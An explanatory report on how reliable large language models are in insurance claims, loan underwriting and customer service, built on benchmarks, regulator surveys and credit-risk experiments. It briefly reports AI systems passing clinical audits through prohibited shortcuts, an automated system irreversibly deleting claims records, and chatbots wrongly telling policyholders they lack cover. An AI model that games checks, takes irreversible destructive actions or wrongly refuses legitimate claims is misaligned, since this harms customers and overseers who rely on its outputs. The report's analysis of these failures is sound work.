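# Why large language models are unreliable for insurance claims, loan underwriting and customer service decisions

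## What are these decisions, and what do language models do in them?

A large language model is a computer system trained on text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Insurers, lenders and customer service departments now use them to help handle individual people's insurance claims, loan applications and refund requests. Often the model only summarises the documents. Sometimes it recommends a decision, and in a few settings it makes the decision with no staff involved.

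The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state insurance regulators, warns in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that language models "may generate information that sounds accurate but is incorrect". How much an error matters depends on what decision the information is used for and who checks it before someone loses money.

### How the decisions work

Claims adjudication means deciding whether an insurance policy covers a loss and how much the insurer owes. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test set that researchers at Fudan University and Nanjing University built from auto, property and health claims, divides the work into stages. The adjuster first checks that the contract and the claimant meet the requirements for a claim, then establishes what happened and what caused the loss. The adjuster then applies the policy's coverage conditions, its exclusions and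 the exceptions to those exclusions, and finally calculates the payment. Each stage breaks down into smaller true-or-false judgments. A clause on disclosure, for example, requires separate judgments on whether the customer told the truth, whether any omission was intentional or grossly negligent, whether it affected the underwriting, and whether the insurer already knew. The average claim in the test set needs about 23 such judgments.

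A wrongful denial leaves policyholders to bear a loss they had paid to insure. They can appeal, but few do. *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight* (Recamara, 2026) cites an analysis of US marketplace health plans by the health policy group KFF, which found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023 and that insurers upheld 56% of the denials they challenged. These figures suggest that some wrong denials stand because nobody contests them, but the remaining 44% is not an estimate of the overall error rate, because appealed cases are not a random sample. A wrongful payment costs the insurer directly and other customers through their premiums.

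Loan underwriting means deciding whether to lend to an applicant, and on what terms. The lender verifies identity and income, weighs existing debts and credit history, values any collateral, and estimates the chance of default. It then compares the result with its lending policy and approves, refuses or prices the loan. Cometa contrasts two ways of doing this in *Fintech and traditional banks supervisory perspectives*. Traditional banks rely on financial statements, credit bureau data and a good deal of expert judgment, and take days or weeks. Online lenders use transaction and behavioural data and decide within minutes, and their staff often see only the cases the software escalates.

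A lender that mistakenly approves a loan can lose the sum it lent, and the borrower is left with a debt they cannot repay. If the lender mistakenly refuses a loan, the applicant goes without the car or house they wanted to buy, and the lender loses the interest. Mistaken refusals are also hard to find afterwards, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

A service request is usually smaller. The service agent identifies the customer, works out what they want, finds the rule that applies (a return window, a fare condition), checks the customer's record against it, and then acts or explains why not. Wrong advice can make a customer miss a deadline or forgo money the company owes them, and a wrong refund costs the company money. Some errors are harder to correct than others. At an August 2026 meeting of US insurance regulators, the Nevada regulator Gennady Stolyarov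 compared a chatbot misinforming a customer, which an employee can correct, with an automated system irreversibly deleting a company's claims records to free up storage, according to the minutes (NAIC, 2026).

### Language models, fitted classifiers and rules engines

"AI" in insurance and credit covers at least three technologies that fail in different ways.

A rules engine applies rules that people wrote, such as refusing an application if the applicant's debts exceed a set share of income, or paying a spoiled-food claim only if a storm cut the power. A fitted classifier is a statistical model, such as logistic regression or a random forest, whose parameters come from past cases with known outcomes. It takes structured data and returns a score, such as a probability of default. The same data normally produce the same score unless someone refits the model.

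A language model takes in text and produces text. *Bridging Data Divides* (Filimonov, 2025), a paper for actuaries, explains that it infers likely sequences of words and does not retrieve facts as a database would. Its output is partly random, and it has not learned from a particular lender's repayment records unless somebody supplies them. It is good at handling material that a classifier cannot use directly, such as policy documents and adjusters' notes. Filimonov proposes giving the two kinds of model separate tasks. In the worked example, a language model identifies contaminants from environmental reports on a property, and a conventional pricing model uses those findings as inputs.

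Much of the public criticism of "AI" in these sectors concerns rules engines and fitted classifiers. According to Recamara, an NAIC survey of 93 health insurers found that 84% used AI or machine learning and 12% applied it to denying prior authorisations, the advance approvals that some treatments require. But NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) shows that the survey deliberately counted generalised linear models, a decades-old statistical technique. The best-known disputed system, Cigna's PxDx, reportedly denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of about 1.2 seconds each. Cigna, which is defending a lawsuit over PxDx, says the system is not AI-powered.

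Lending is similar. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that European banking supervisors held with 13 banks using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. For credit scoring, the banks mainly used decision-tree models, which are fitted classifiers, and none let a model keep learning after deployment. The sample is small, and the supervisors warn against generalising from it. In the UK, foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) made up only 17% of AI uses in a 2024 survey by the financial regulators, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024). Newer surveys show much wider use of generative AI.

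Evidence about one technology is therefore weak evidence about another. A scorecard may be biased or have a good record, but neither shows how a language model would perform in its place. The technologies are also used together. A language model may read an applicant's payslips, a classifier may turn the extracted income into a score, and a rules engine may apply the cut-off. If the language model misreads a payslip, the decision will be based on the wrong income even if the other two components work correctly.

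### What role the model has today

In these workflows, a language model can read and summarise the file, recommend an outcome, or decide and act on its own. Even a model that only summarises can contribute to a wrong decision. For example, an adjuster may deny a valid claim because the summary left out an exception to a policy exclusion.

In insurance, reading documents is by far the best-documented role. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, which produces new text or other content. Most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. About 64% of the reported uses were internal tools, for example for extracting data from invoices and medical reports. The US evidence is similar. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the regulators at the August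 2026 meeting that insurers mostly use AI to summarise claims for adjusters and to turn unstructured underwriting submissions into structured data. Agents, meaning language models that can act through software tools, were mostly in early pilots.

Project Nemo, from the insurer Allianz, is an example of a system that recommends. It launched in Australia in July 2025 for claims of up to AUD 500 for food that spoils in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven software agents. One plans the workflow, one protects data, and others check the coverage, match the claim to a recorded weather event, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payout. The last agent writes a summary for an employee, who decides on the payment. The agents finish in under five minutes, and Allianz reports an 80% cut in processing and settlement time.

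Allianz's later statement, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, instead emphasizes that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers and that dashboards compare the system's outputs with actual claim outcomes. This is compatible with human approval of every payment, but it suggests that people check denials most closely, where a mistake would hurt the customer most. Neither statement names the underlying models or gives an error rate.

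The same Allianz statement says the company processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025 fully automatically, with no human involvement. Text-recognition software reads the invoice, "AI models" check fields such as the date and policy number against the policy data, and uncertain cases go to staff. Allianz does not say that these are language models, so the figure shows how far automation has gone in simple claims but gives little indication of whether language models do the reasoning.

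There is less public evidence about lending. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 54% of surveyed financial firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk and underwriting. Across all their activities, 75% of firms had adopted classical machine learning, 71% generative AI and 52% agents, but the survey does not break these figures down by use. Given the account by Singh and colleagues, the most plausible reading is that fitted classifiers still produce the credit scores, and language models, if used at all, process the related documents. There is little evidence of lenders letting a language model make the credit decision itself.

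Language models deal most directly with the public in customer service. In the Cambridge survey, 74% of firms used AI-powered customer support, again counting pilots. The US insurer Allstate's system is explicitly a language model, and Hemenway's *Allstate Introduces Large Language Model, ALLIE* (2026) reported its introduction in August. By November, chief executive Tom Wilson said that ALLIE "has been expanded to handle millions of service calls", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls* (2026). His remark suggests that the model answers customers itself, but does not show whether it can also change a policy or issue a payment. Hemenway's *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* (2026) reports that the company also plans an agent to act as a personal assistant to customers.

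Imsirovic argued to the regulators that five things matter more than labels such as "generative" and "agentic", which do not indicate how much is at stake: the importance of the decision, the system's freedom to act, whether the company can explain a result, how fast the system can change, and how far the insurer depends on an outside supplier. An agent that processes narrowly defined policy amendments needs clear limits and a way to reverse errors. Imsirovic placed agents that pay claims or make underwriting decisions in the most demanding category.

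### Accuracy, precision, recall and AUC

Tests of these systems report a few standard measures, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose ten people apply for a loan, of whom two would default and eight would repay. A model gives each applicant a risk score between 0 and 1. The defaulters score 0.9 and 0.4. One repayer scores 0.6, and the other seven score 0.3 or less. The lender refuses anyone above 0.5, so it turns away one defaulter and one person who would have repaid.

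| Measure | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases decided correctly | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that were rightly flagged | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| Recall | Share of true cases that were flagged | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| AUC | Chance that a random defaulter scores above a random repayer | 15 of 16 pairs, or 0.94 |

The AUC comes from comparing every defaulter with every repayer, which makes 16 pairs. The defaulter at 0.9 outranks all eight repayers, and the defaulter at 0.4 outranks seven. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

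A lender that approved all ten applicants would also be 80% accurate, with a recall of zero, so high accuracy may mean very little where defaults or frauds are rare. If the lender lowered the cut-off to 0.35, it would catch both defaulters, and recall would rise to 100%, precision to 67% and accuracy to 90%. The AUC would not change, because it measures how applicants are ranked, regardless of the cut-off. None of the four measures reflects how much each kind of error costs.

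### Why reliability is more than average accuracy

Reliability here means behaving correctly, repeatably and predictably across cases. Two systems can each be right on 95% of claims, yet one can be much safer to use. If a system's errors all fall on illegible invoices, the company can send those invoices to staff, but if they are scattered among ordinary-looking claims, it has no obvious place to put a check. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether errors fall mostly on one group of customers, or whether the same file would get the same answer tomorrow.

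A model is more likely to make a mistake when a decision requires many judgments. If a model got each of the 23 judgments in a typical *InsClaimBench* claim right 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 23 right in only about 31% of claims (0.95^23). Real errors are not independent, and some do not affect the outcome, so this figure only illustrates the effect. The effect explains how a model can look excellent on single questions and mediocre on whole claim files.

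Predictability also depends on the resources and permissions a model is given. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which a larger computing budget improved models' performance on simulated cyberattacks by 59% without any retraining. Cyberattacks are far removed from insurance, but in insurance too, more time, better tools or wider permissions can change a system's behaviour while the model stays the same. Approval of a model therefore doesn't cover every way of deploying it.

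### How to read tests of older models

Most published tests used models older than the strongest ones available in December 2026. Even *InsClaimBench*, published in October 2026, covers GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B. None of these is the strongest available, and some are smaller versions built for speed and low cost. The published error rates apply to the models tested, and the best current models will probably do better on the same tasks, especially tasks that require careful reading or arithmetic.

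We have less reason to expect newer models to do better when the file lacks information needed for the decision. Failures that persist across several generations of models also deserve more weight than a single poor score. Companies may not use the newest model for a customer's case. EIOPA found that insurers rely heavily on outside providers, buying finished products or building on pre-trained models. A company that must test a system before using it, and then pay for every call, has reasons to run something older or cheaper. Companies seldom publish results for the systems they use, though these are the results relevant to their customers.

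## How accurately do language models decide insurance claims?

On *InsClaimBench*, the most detailed public test, six language models available in September 2026 correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of claims. They got both the decision and the amount right in only 48% to 73%. The test contains 3,780 claim files and 86,656 separate rule judgments across motor, property, critical illness and medical insurance. Its files are synthetic. Some tests that use real claims or real coverage rules give better results, and others give worse.

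### One claim, from the first rule to the payout

The benchmark groups an adjuster's judgments about the rules into three modules: *contract and claim eligibility*, *event and causation*, and *coverage and exclusions*. The insurer pays only if the claim passes all three.

The researchers publish one worked example, a medical claim for CNY 24,000. The policy was in force and the customer had disclosed everything required, so the claim passes on eligibility. The medical event happened during the waiting period, an initial stretch in which the policy normally does not pay. But the policy makes an exception for accidents, and the exception applies here, so the claim passes the second module too. An exclusion also matches the facts. Under the benchmark's logic, an exclusion blocks payment only if four things hold:

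*condition present* AND *connected to the loss* AND *exclusion legally valid* AND NOT *exception applies*

In this claim an exception does apply, so the exclusion has no effect and the insurer must pay.

The next step is to subtract from the bill the CNY 2,000 that falls outside the policy's scope and the CNY 10,000 the customer has already received from another source, which leaves CNY 12,000. The policy reimburses half of the first CNY 10,000 and all of the rest, so the customer receives 5,000 + 2,000 = CNY 7,000. If only CNY 6,500 remained under the policy limit, the payout would be CNY 6,500.

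Small oversights have large effects in a claim like this. A model that failed to apply the accident exception would refuse the claim, and the customer would lose the full CNY 7,000. If it approved the claim but did not deduct the other compensation, it would pay CNY 17,000.

### Payout decisions and amounts

The researchers first asked each model about one rule at a time, giving it the claim file and the rule's text. They then asked for each module judgment and the payout decision in separate requests, which included the claim file but not the rule texts or the model's earlier answers. If the model decided to pay, they asked for the amount in a further request. They counted an amount as correct if it was within one yuan or 0.01% of the reference amount, whichever was larger.

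| Model | Single rules right (%) | Claims with every rule right (%) | Payout decision right (%) | Decision and amount right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 36.9 | 80.1 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.6 | 32.0 | 79.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.9 | 26.4 | 76.6 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.5 | 15.0 | 74.2 | 47.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.3 | 14.7 | 80.2 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87.1 | 26.5 | 77.5 | 69.2 |

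The payout decision is an easy test because it has only two possible answers. Kimi K2.6 scored highest on it, but its score fell by 16 points when the amount also had to be right. Qwen3.5-27B's score fell by 27 points. When Qwen3.5-27B correctly approved a claim, its payout was off by 29% on average, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The payout scores also combine wrong denials with wrong payments, so they do not show how often a model would refuse a valid claim.

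All six models did worst on event and causation, scoring 70% to 76%. They scored 79% to 93% on eligibility and coverage. At least for the strongest models, causation errors were less likely than the other errors to come with a wrong payout decision. When GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged causation, its payout decision was also wrong 42% of the time, compared with 63% for eligibility errors and 59% for coverage errors. But it made so many more causation errors that they accompanied more than half of its wrong payout decisions.

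Medical claims were the hardest type for every model, with payout decisions right in 65% to 74% of cases. Kimi K2.6, for example, decided 87% of motor claims correctly but only 70% of medical ones. An insurer that tested a model on motor claims would learn little about how it handles medical claims. Medical claims were harder even though they require fewer judgments, about 17 per claim in the benchmark compared with about 25 for a motor claim.

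### How errors compound

GPT-5.6 Sol got 95.48% of individual rules right, but an average claim involves about 23 of these judgments, so errors compound. The model got every rule right in 36.9% of claims, close to the roughly 35% expected if its errors were independent (0.9548^23).

The effect is larger for claims with more rules. Property claims need about 28 judgments and critical illness claims about 14, so at the same accuracy per rule, 27% of property claims and 52% of critical illness claims would have no errors. Accounting for the benchmark's mix of claim types raises the overall prediction to about 36%, which is even closer to the measured figure.

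This calculation fits other models badly because their errors cluster in certain claims. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 87.1% of rules right, or about three errors per claim. If those errors were independent, only about 4% of claims would have no errors, but 26.5% had none. Part of the reason is that the model repeatedly got some rules wrong, including one property rule that it misjudged in 77% of the relevant claims. Kimi K2.6 got more rules right, 89.3%, but only 14.7% of its claims had no errors. An insurer choosing between the two on rule accuracy alone would pick the model that makes mistakes in more claims.

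Most claims with a rule error still ended in the right payout decision. Depending on the model, 48% to 67% of all claims had at least one wrong rule judgment but a correct decision to pay or refuse. This is partly because many errors don't affect the outcome. For example, if a policy had lapsed before the loss, the claim fails even if the model misapplies an exclusion.

GPT-5.6 Sol also made the wrong payout decision in about one in seven of the claims where it got every rule right. A rules engine applying the experts' formula to the same judgments would have decided all of these claims correctly. The researchers asked for judgments on the rules and payout decisions in separate requests, so the mismatch shows that the model's answers were inconsistent with one another, but not where a single line of reasoning went wrong.

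### When one fact changes

Real claims change as evidence arrives, and an adjuster has to revise some conclusions and keep others. To test this, the researchers wrote 375 base claims and about nine variants of each, which gave 3,405 pairs. Each variant changes the facts behind one rule judgment so that the right answer reverses, and leaves unrelated evidence unchanged. In the worked example, changing the accident to an illness would remove the exception to the waiting period and reduce the correct payout from CNY 7,000 to nothing.

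The models followed such changes better for single rules than for modules. For rules whose correct answer changed, GPT-5.6 Sol was right both before and after the change in 84% of cases, and Qwen3.5-27B in 69%. For modules, the figures were 68% and 51%. Even when a model had judged the original module correctly, it got the changed version wrong 29% to 40% of the time.

A model that rarely changes its answers can look dependable if a company checks only for stable answers. Qwen3.5-27B kept its answer 94% of the time when a module judgment should have stayed the same, more than any other model, but changed its answer only 52% of the time when the judgment should have changed.

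Models sometimes got the payout wrong even when they judged the rules correctly. In pairs where a model had judged every changed rule correctly and calculated the original payout correctly, it still got the variant's payout wrong 9% to 19% of the time.

The researchers also selected pairs in which a module judgment should change but the payout should not, and in which the model got both payouts right. In 27% to 68% of these pairs, the model still misjudged a module that changed. Each percentage is based on only 111 to 147 pairs. Under the formula in the worked example, payment requires all three modules to pass, so the insurer should refuse all of these claims both before and after the change. The refusal would be correct, but the insurer might give the customer the wrong reason, and the customer might then gather evidence on the wrong point for an appeal.

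*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on questions about de-identified hospital records, such as whether staff had followed a protocol. The systems reached the right verdict in 65% to 76% of cases. Their scores fell by 5 to 15 points, and their ranking changed, when verdicts that relied on prohibited shortcuts no longer received credit. Insurers review records in a similar way when they assess medical claims, although the benchmark tested clinical audits rather than insurance claims. An insurer that audits only final outcomes would miss these shortcuts.

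### How much weight the benchmark can bear

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the six models tested, also wrote the claim files. A model might interpret its own writing more easily, so the researchers had DeepSeek V4 Pro write a second set and tested all six models again. Across 24 comparisons by model and insurance type, payout accuracy differed between the two sets by at most 1.09 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. An advantage for GPT-5.6 Sol on its own files is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

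Even with this check, the files were not realistic. The generators supplied evidence that settled every rule as true or false, but the researchers acknowledge that real files contain gaps, inconsistencies and conflicting evidence. All the inputs were also text, so the models did not have to read photographs of damage or poor scans of invoices. The same models would therefore probably score lower on real files.

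Four claims experts reviewed about 10% of the claim families without seeing the reference answers. They got 96.8% of payout decisions and 96.3% of amounts right, while the models decided at most 80% of claims correctly. These results are not directly comparable, because the experts had the rule texts and the calculation rules, while the models decided the claims without the rule texts. On single rules, where both had the text, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.5% and the experts 94.0%.

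The missing rule texts may also explain some of the models' weakness on causation. Every model did worst on this module, although it was the experts' best, at 97.6%. In the worked example, the module includes the waiting period, which few people would classify as causation, so a model that had not seen the formula could easily have left it out. The benchmark therefore probably understates what these models could do with the full rules, which an insurer would have good reason to provide.

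The experts got 6% of individual rules wrong, yet they got every rule right in 92.5% of claims. Both figures can be true only if the experts misjudged most of the rules in the few claims where they made any mistake. This suggests that they misread whole files or that the scoring went wrong, which makes the human baseline less certain. Outsiders can't easily check because the researchers have not released the full rule inventory or the formulas.

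No model newer than the original six appears to have a published score on this benchmark. The closest evidence on newer models is Coverage Cat's *How well does AI handle insurance tasks?*, from November 2026. Coverage Cat, which sells insurance, asked models to find the facts needed for a quote, compare offers, choose one the customer qualified for, and submit an application only with consent. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon completed all 48 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 47.

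Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed only 33, but it had the right values in every task and mostly failed on the required format. Given a more specific template, it passed 95 of 96 attempts. The best new models can follow short, explicit insurance rules, but the tasks came from only eight rule templates, and AI wrote the answer keys, which no independent insurance expert has reviewed. None of the tasks involved deciding a claim or calculating what the insurer owed.

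### Medical reviews and real claims

InsLogicBench, which Liu and colleagues presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, tests whether a model can reason from the facts of a case and the clauses of a policy to a verdict on the claim. *InsClaimBench* also scores the amount and each intermediate judgment, which exposed many of the failures described above. Kimi K2.6 would have ranked first if *InsClaimBench* had scored only the verdict.

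Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, gave six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, South Korea's official criteria for reimbursing drugs for three gynaecological cancers. The models in the Chinese benchmark had no such rules. The six models judged 222 invented patients as eligible, ineligible or impossible to determine from the information given. Overall accuracy was 78% to 89%. When the file contained enough information, the models recognised 93% to 99% of eligible patients and 86% to 97% of ineligible ones.

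The models did much worse when a required fact was missing. The correct answer in those cases was that the claim could not yet be decided, and the models gave it only 45% to 70% of the time. Otherwise, they usually assumed that the patient met the requirement. This assumption caused 196 of the 235 errors across all the models. Instructing the models to check each requirement step by step made no significant difference.

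In South Korea, the insurer may review a claim after the hospital has already given the drug, so the hospital can bear the cost of a mistaken approval. The files in *InsClaimBench* contain evidence on every rule, so its scores do not measure how often models mistakenly approve claims when evidence is missing.

Scores fall further when the model has to carry out the whole review. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski et al., 2026) simulates a US health insurer's review of whether a treatment is medically necessary, the kind of decision at issue in lawsuits over denial algorithms. The agent had to take in the request, find the relevant policy in a handbook of 1,290 documents, pass the case through nurse and physician review, and issue a decision. In May 2026, the best system, which used Claude Opus 4.6, completed 41% of attempts correctly. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 17% correctly in the same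 software.

An attempt failed if the agent skipped a required step or wrote an inadequate review note, even if it reached the right decision, so the 41% is not the share of correct coverage decisions. Chen and colleagues analysed failures across all three of their settings (insurer reviews, hospital paperwork and care planning). Errors of medical or procedural judgment accounted for 35% of failures, unfinished workflows for 23% and misread policy criteria for 13%. Invented facts accounted for less than 1%, so a check for fabricated statements would have caught almost none of the failures.

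GPT-5.5 completed 32% of insurer reviews correctly when it handled them one at a time, but under 3% when it was given all 25 in a single session, because it opened many cases at once and left most unfinished. Each setting had only 25 tasks, so small differences between models mean little, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to chance. Giving the agent one case at a time is an easy way to avoid it.

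*AI-Based Claims Handling* (Winder, Hommel and Hildebrand, 2025), a study from Switzerland, provides the most favourable evidence. The researchers compared language models with insurance clerks on standardised exam cases, tested the models on simulated claims in four areas of insurance, and compared their assessments of real claims with those of an expert claims administrator. They report near-perfect assessments of simple claims and up to 94% accuracy on complex claims involving several parties and policies, often better than the human benchmark. These results predate all the others here, so older models cannot explain the lower scores elsewhere.

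Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks and from what counts as success. "Up to 94%" is the best result on complex claims, not the average. A model can also match an administrator's assessment without getting each intermediate judgment right or completing every step of a workflow. Still, the Swiss results make it implausible that language models are bad at claims in general. They support using models on simple, well-documented claims, the kind that insurers such as Allianz have automated most.

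*Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) describes a language model, further trained on real warranty claims, that recommends the corrective action an adjuster should take next. The model does not decide whether the warranty covers the loss or how much to pay. The researchers conclude that systems relying only on general-purpose models are a poor fit for the data insurers handle, and they advise against using a language model as an opaque decision-maker for the whole claim.

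### What chatbots tell policyholders

Policyholders also use language models to decide whether to claim. Seo and colleagues cite a report that people in the United States send ChatGPT 1.6 to 1.9 million messages about health insurance each week. Someone who asks a chatbot about a loss may get a wrong answer before the insurer has seen a claim.

The US law firm McGuireWoods argued in July 2026 that chatbots too often tell policyholders they have no cover. One reason it gives is that models learn from texts that emphasise general rules and may leave out the exceptions that help a particular customer. The other is that models hedge when the law is unsettled, and a customer may take "coverage may be excluded" as a no. US insurance law often favours the policyholder in these situations. Courts read ambiguous wording in favour of coverage and interpret exclusions narrowly, and the insurer has to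 prove that an exclusion applies. A chatbot that reads an exclusion literally could therefore dismiss a claim that a court would uphold.

The firm has an interest in this argument, since it recommends hiring experienced coverage lawyers instead. It does not measure how often chatbots wrongly deny coverage. It cites Stanford research in which general-purpose models fabricated legal content in response to 58% to 82% of legal queries, but that research is from 2025 at the latest and did not test coverage advice. It also quotes OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill", which OpenAI made in a motion to dismiss a lawsuit, where it had reason to play down what the product does.

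The available measurements do not show that models generally lean towards denying claims. In the South Korean test, models that lacked a necessary fact wrongly declared 28% to 50% of the patients eligible and at most 5% ineligible. But that test used a detailed public rulebook, while disputes over a US business policy often depend on ambiguous wording and state law. Models might lean the other way in those disputes.

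People with no commercial interest in legal fees are also concerned about wrong refusals. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) presents a collection of legal and medical texts for building tools that predict the outcome of health insurance appeals. One intended use is patient self-help, but the paper warns that such a tool could wrongly convince a patient that an appeal is hopeless.

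Even if chatbots wrongly told customers they were covered as often as they wrongly told them they were not, the second mistake would be harder to detect. The insurer checks the claims that customers file, but a customer who is told they are not covered may never file one, so neither the insurer nor a regulator has any record of the mistake.

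## Can a language model tell who will repay a loan?

A lender has to predict whether an applicant will still be making payments months or years from now, whereas a claims adjuster decides whether a policy covers something that has already happened. In the tests published so far, language models predict repayment better than chance, and sometimes better than a statistical model built from a few hundred past loans. Once a lender has several thousand past loans with known outcomes, a good classifier fitted to them ranks applicants at least as well as a language model, and usually better.

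### Ranking applicants and pricing their loans

A lender needs to rank applicants by risk to decide whom to refuse, and it needs each applicant's probability of default to set the interest rate. Suppose it makes one-year loans and loses 60% of the principal whenever a borrower defaults. If 10% of borrowers default, the others must pay about 6.7% interest to cover the losses (0.10 × 0.60 ÷ 0.90). If a model puts the risk at 5%, the lender will think 3.2% is enough. A model could estimate every applicant's risk at half its true value and still rank them all correctly, so its AUC would not change.

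Banks also use default probabilities to set aside money for losses and to calculate how much capital they must hold. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) note in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* that regulators therefore look at how closely predicted default rates match actual ones (calibration), as well as how well a model ranks borrowers by risk.

A classifier fitted to the lender's own past borrowers learns which signs predict default and how strongly. A prompted language model may have learned that late payments are generally a bad sign, but it cannot determine how much a late payment raises the default rate among this lender's customers unless someone supplies the figures.

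### Claude Sonnet 5 and a random forest

The most direct comparison is *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, August 2026). It used a public dataset of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, 22.1% of whom defaulted. The dataset lists 23 facts about each client, including the credit limit, age, education, recent bills and payments, and whether recent payments were late. Datta and Prahallad fitted several classifiers to data on 24,000 clients and tested them on 2,000 others.

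The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same facts as text, along with 12 example clients, six of whom had defaulted. For each new client, the model returned a yes-or-no prediction and a number between 0 and 1, which the researchers treated as its estimate of the probability of default. They sent 20 clients per request and turned off extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before answering.

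| Model | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict that nobody defaults | 77.9 | – | 0 | – |
| Logistic regression | 81.1 | 70.8 | 24.7 | 0.733 |
| Random forest | 82.1 | 66.8 | 37.3 | 0.790 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78.9 | 52.5 | 47.3 | 0.719 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, eight facts per client | 78.6 | 51.5 | 54.3 | 0.723 |

The forest rated a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer 79% of the time, compared with 72% for Sonnet 5. Still, with only 12 examples, Sonnet 5 did almost as well as a logistic regression fitted to 24,000 clients, so it evidently contains some useful general knowledge about credit risk. The forest did better because it could also learn how the facts interact among these clients.

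### Why the language model caught more defaulters

Sonnet 5 had higher recall than the forest, but it also flagged more good clients by mistake. Of the 442 defaulters among the 2,000 clients, Sonnet 5 caught about 209 and the forest caught about 165, a difference of 44. Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged about 189 good clients and the forest about 82, a difference of 107. A lender that refused everyone flagged would therefore do better with Sonnet 5 only if an average default cost more than about 2.4 times the profit on an average good client (107 ÷ 44).

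Defaults often do cost that much, but the lender can catch more defaulters without a language model. Standard software flags a client only if the forest puts the probability of default above 50%. Lowering that cut-off would flag more defaulters, but also more clients who would repay. The lender can also refit the forest with a heavier penalty for missing defaulters, a technique called class-weighting.

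In a separate experiment on 6,000 clients, Datta and Prahallad found that class-weighting raised the forest's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.458 to 0.538. The language model's best F1 score with any prompt was 0.529. Repeating the defaulters in the forest's training data worked almost as well as class-weighting, giving a recall of 56% and an implied precision of about 51.5%. That is level with the language model's best prompt. Sonnet 5's higher recall therefore comes from a different cut-off, not from predicting better who will repay.

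The prompt also affected how many clients the model flagged. When the researchers gave it only the eight facts that most influenced the random forest's predictions, its recall rose to 54%. When they used borderline cases as the 12 examples, recall fell to 35%. Across all these prompts, AUC stayed between 0.71 and 0.73. A lender that edited its prompt could therefore refuse many more or many fewer people without getting better at predicting who would repay. Telling the model to "act as a trained Random Forest" made no significant difference.

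### Combining the two models

Datta and Prahallad then added the forest's probability and yes-or-no decision to the eight facts in the prompt. The language model's AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.78, and its recall was 49%, 12 percentage points above the forest's. They recommend this hybrid because it ranks borrowers about as well as the forest does and catches more defaulters.

Their own results make the recommendation hard to justify. The hybrid's AUC was 0.008 lower than that of the forest alone, a small but statistically significant difference. Its F1 score of 0.524 was higher than the ordinary forest's but not the class-weighted forest's, which came from a different test sample. A lender that already has the forest could get similar results by reweighting it, without paying for a language model call or adding another component that can fail.

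Adding the language model's answers to the forest's inputs didn't improve its predictions either. The language model's confidence was the forest's most important input, yet AUC changed by −0.002 and recall by +0.002, and neither change was significant. This is probably because both models used the same facts. Giving the language model the outputs of three classifiers was no better than giving it one, and it lowered recall.

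The experiment covers one dataset, one language model and one set of 12 examples per prompt. Extended thinking or a stronger model might do better. The dataset has been public for years, so Sonnet 5 may have seen parts of it in training, which would inflate its score. The clients also held a card already, and the facts included their recent payment record, which most new applicants don't have with the lender.

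Older comparisons had similar results. In October 2025, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* reported AUCs of 0.61 to 0.67 for small open models, compared with 0.73 for a fitted classifier.

### When a lender has few past loans

The strongest recent evidence for language models comes from lending with no data on past outcomes. *JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Jev, a commercial language model that reads a case and a yes-or-no question and returns the probability of "yes".

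Ordinary code first uses European banking guidelines to calculate warning signs, such as an instalment paid at least five days late. Jev takes these signs as input, along with the application and credit history. It estimates the probability that the applicant will have difficulty repaying and, separately, the probability that the applicant's occupation makes them a high risk. The risk score is the product of these two probabilities.

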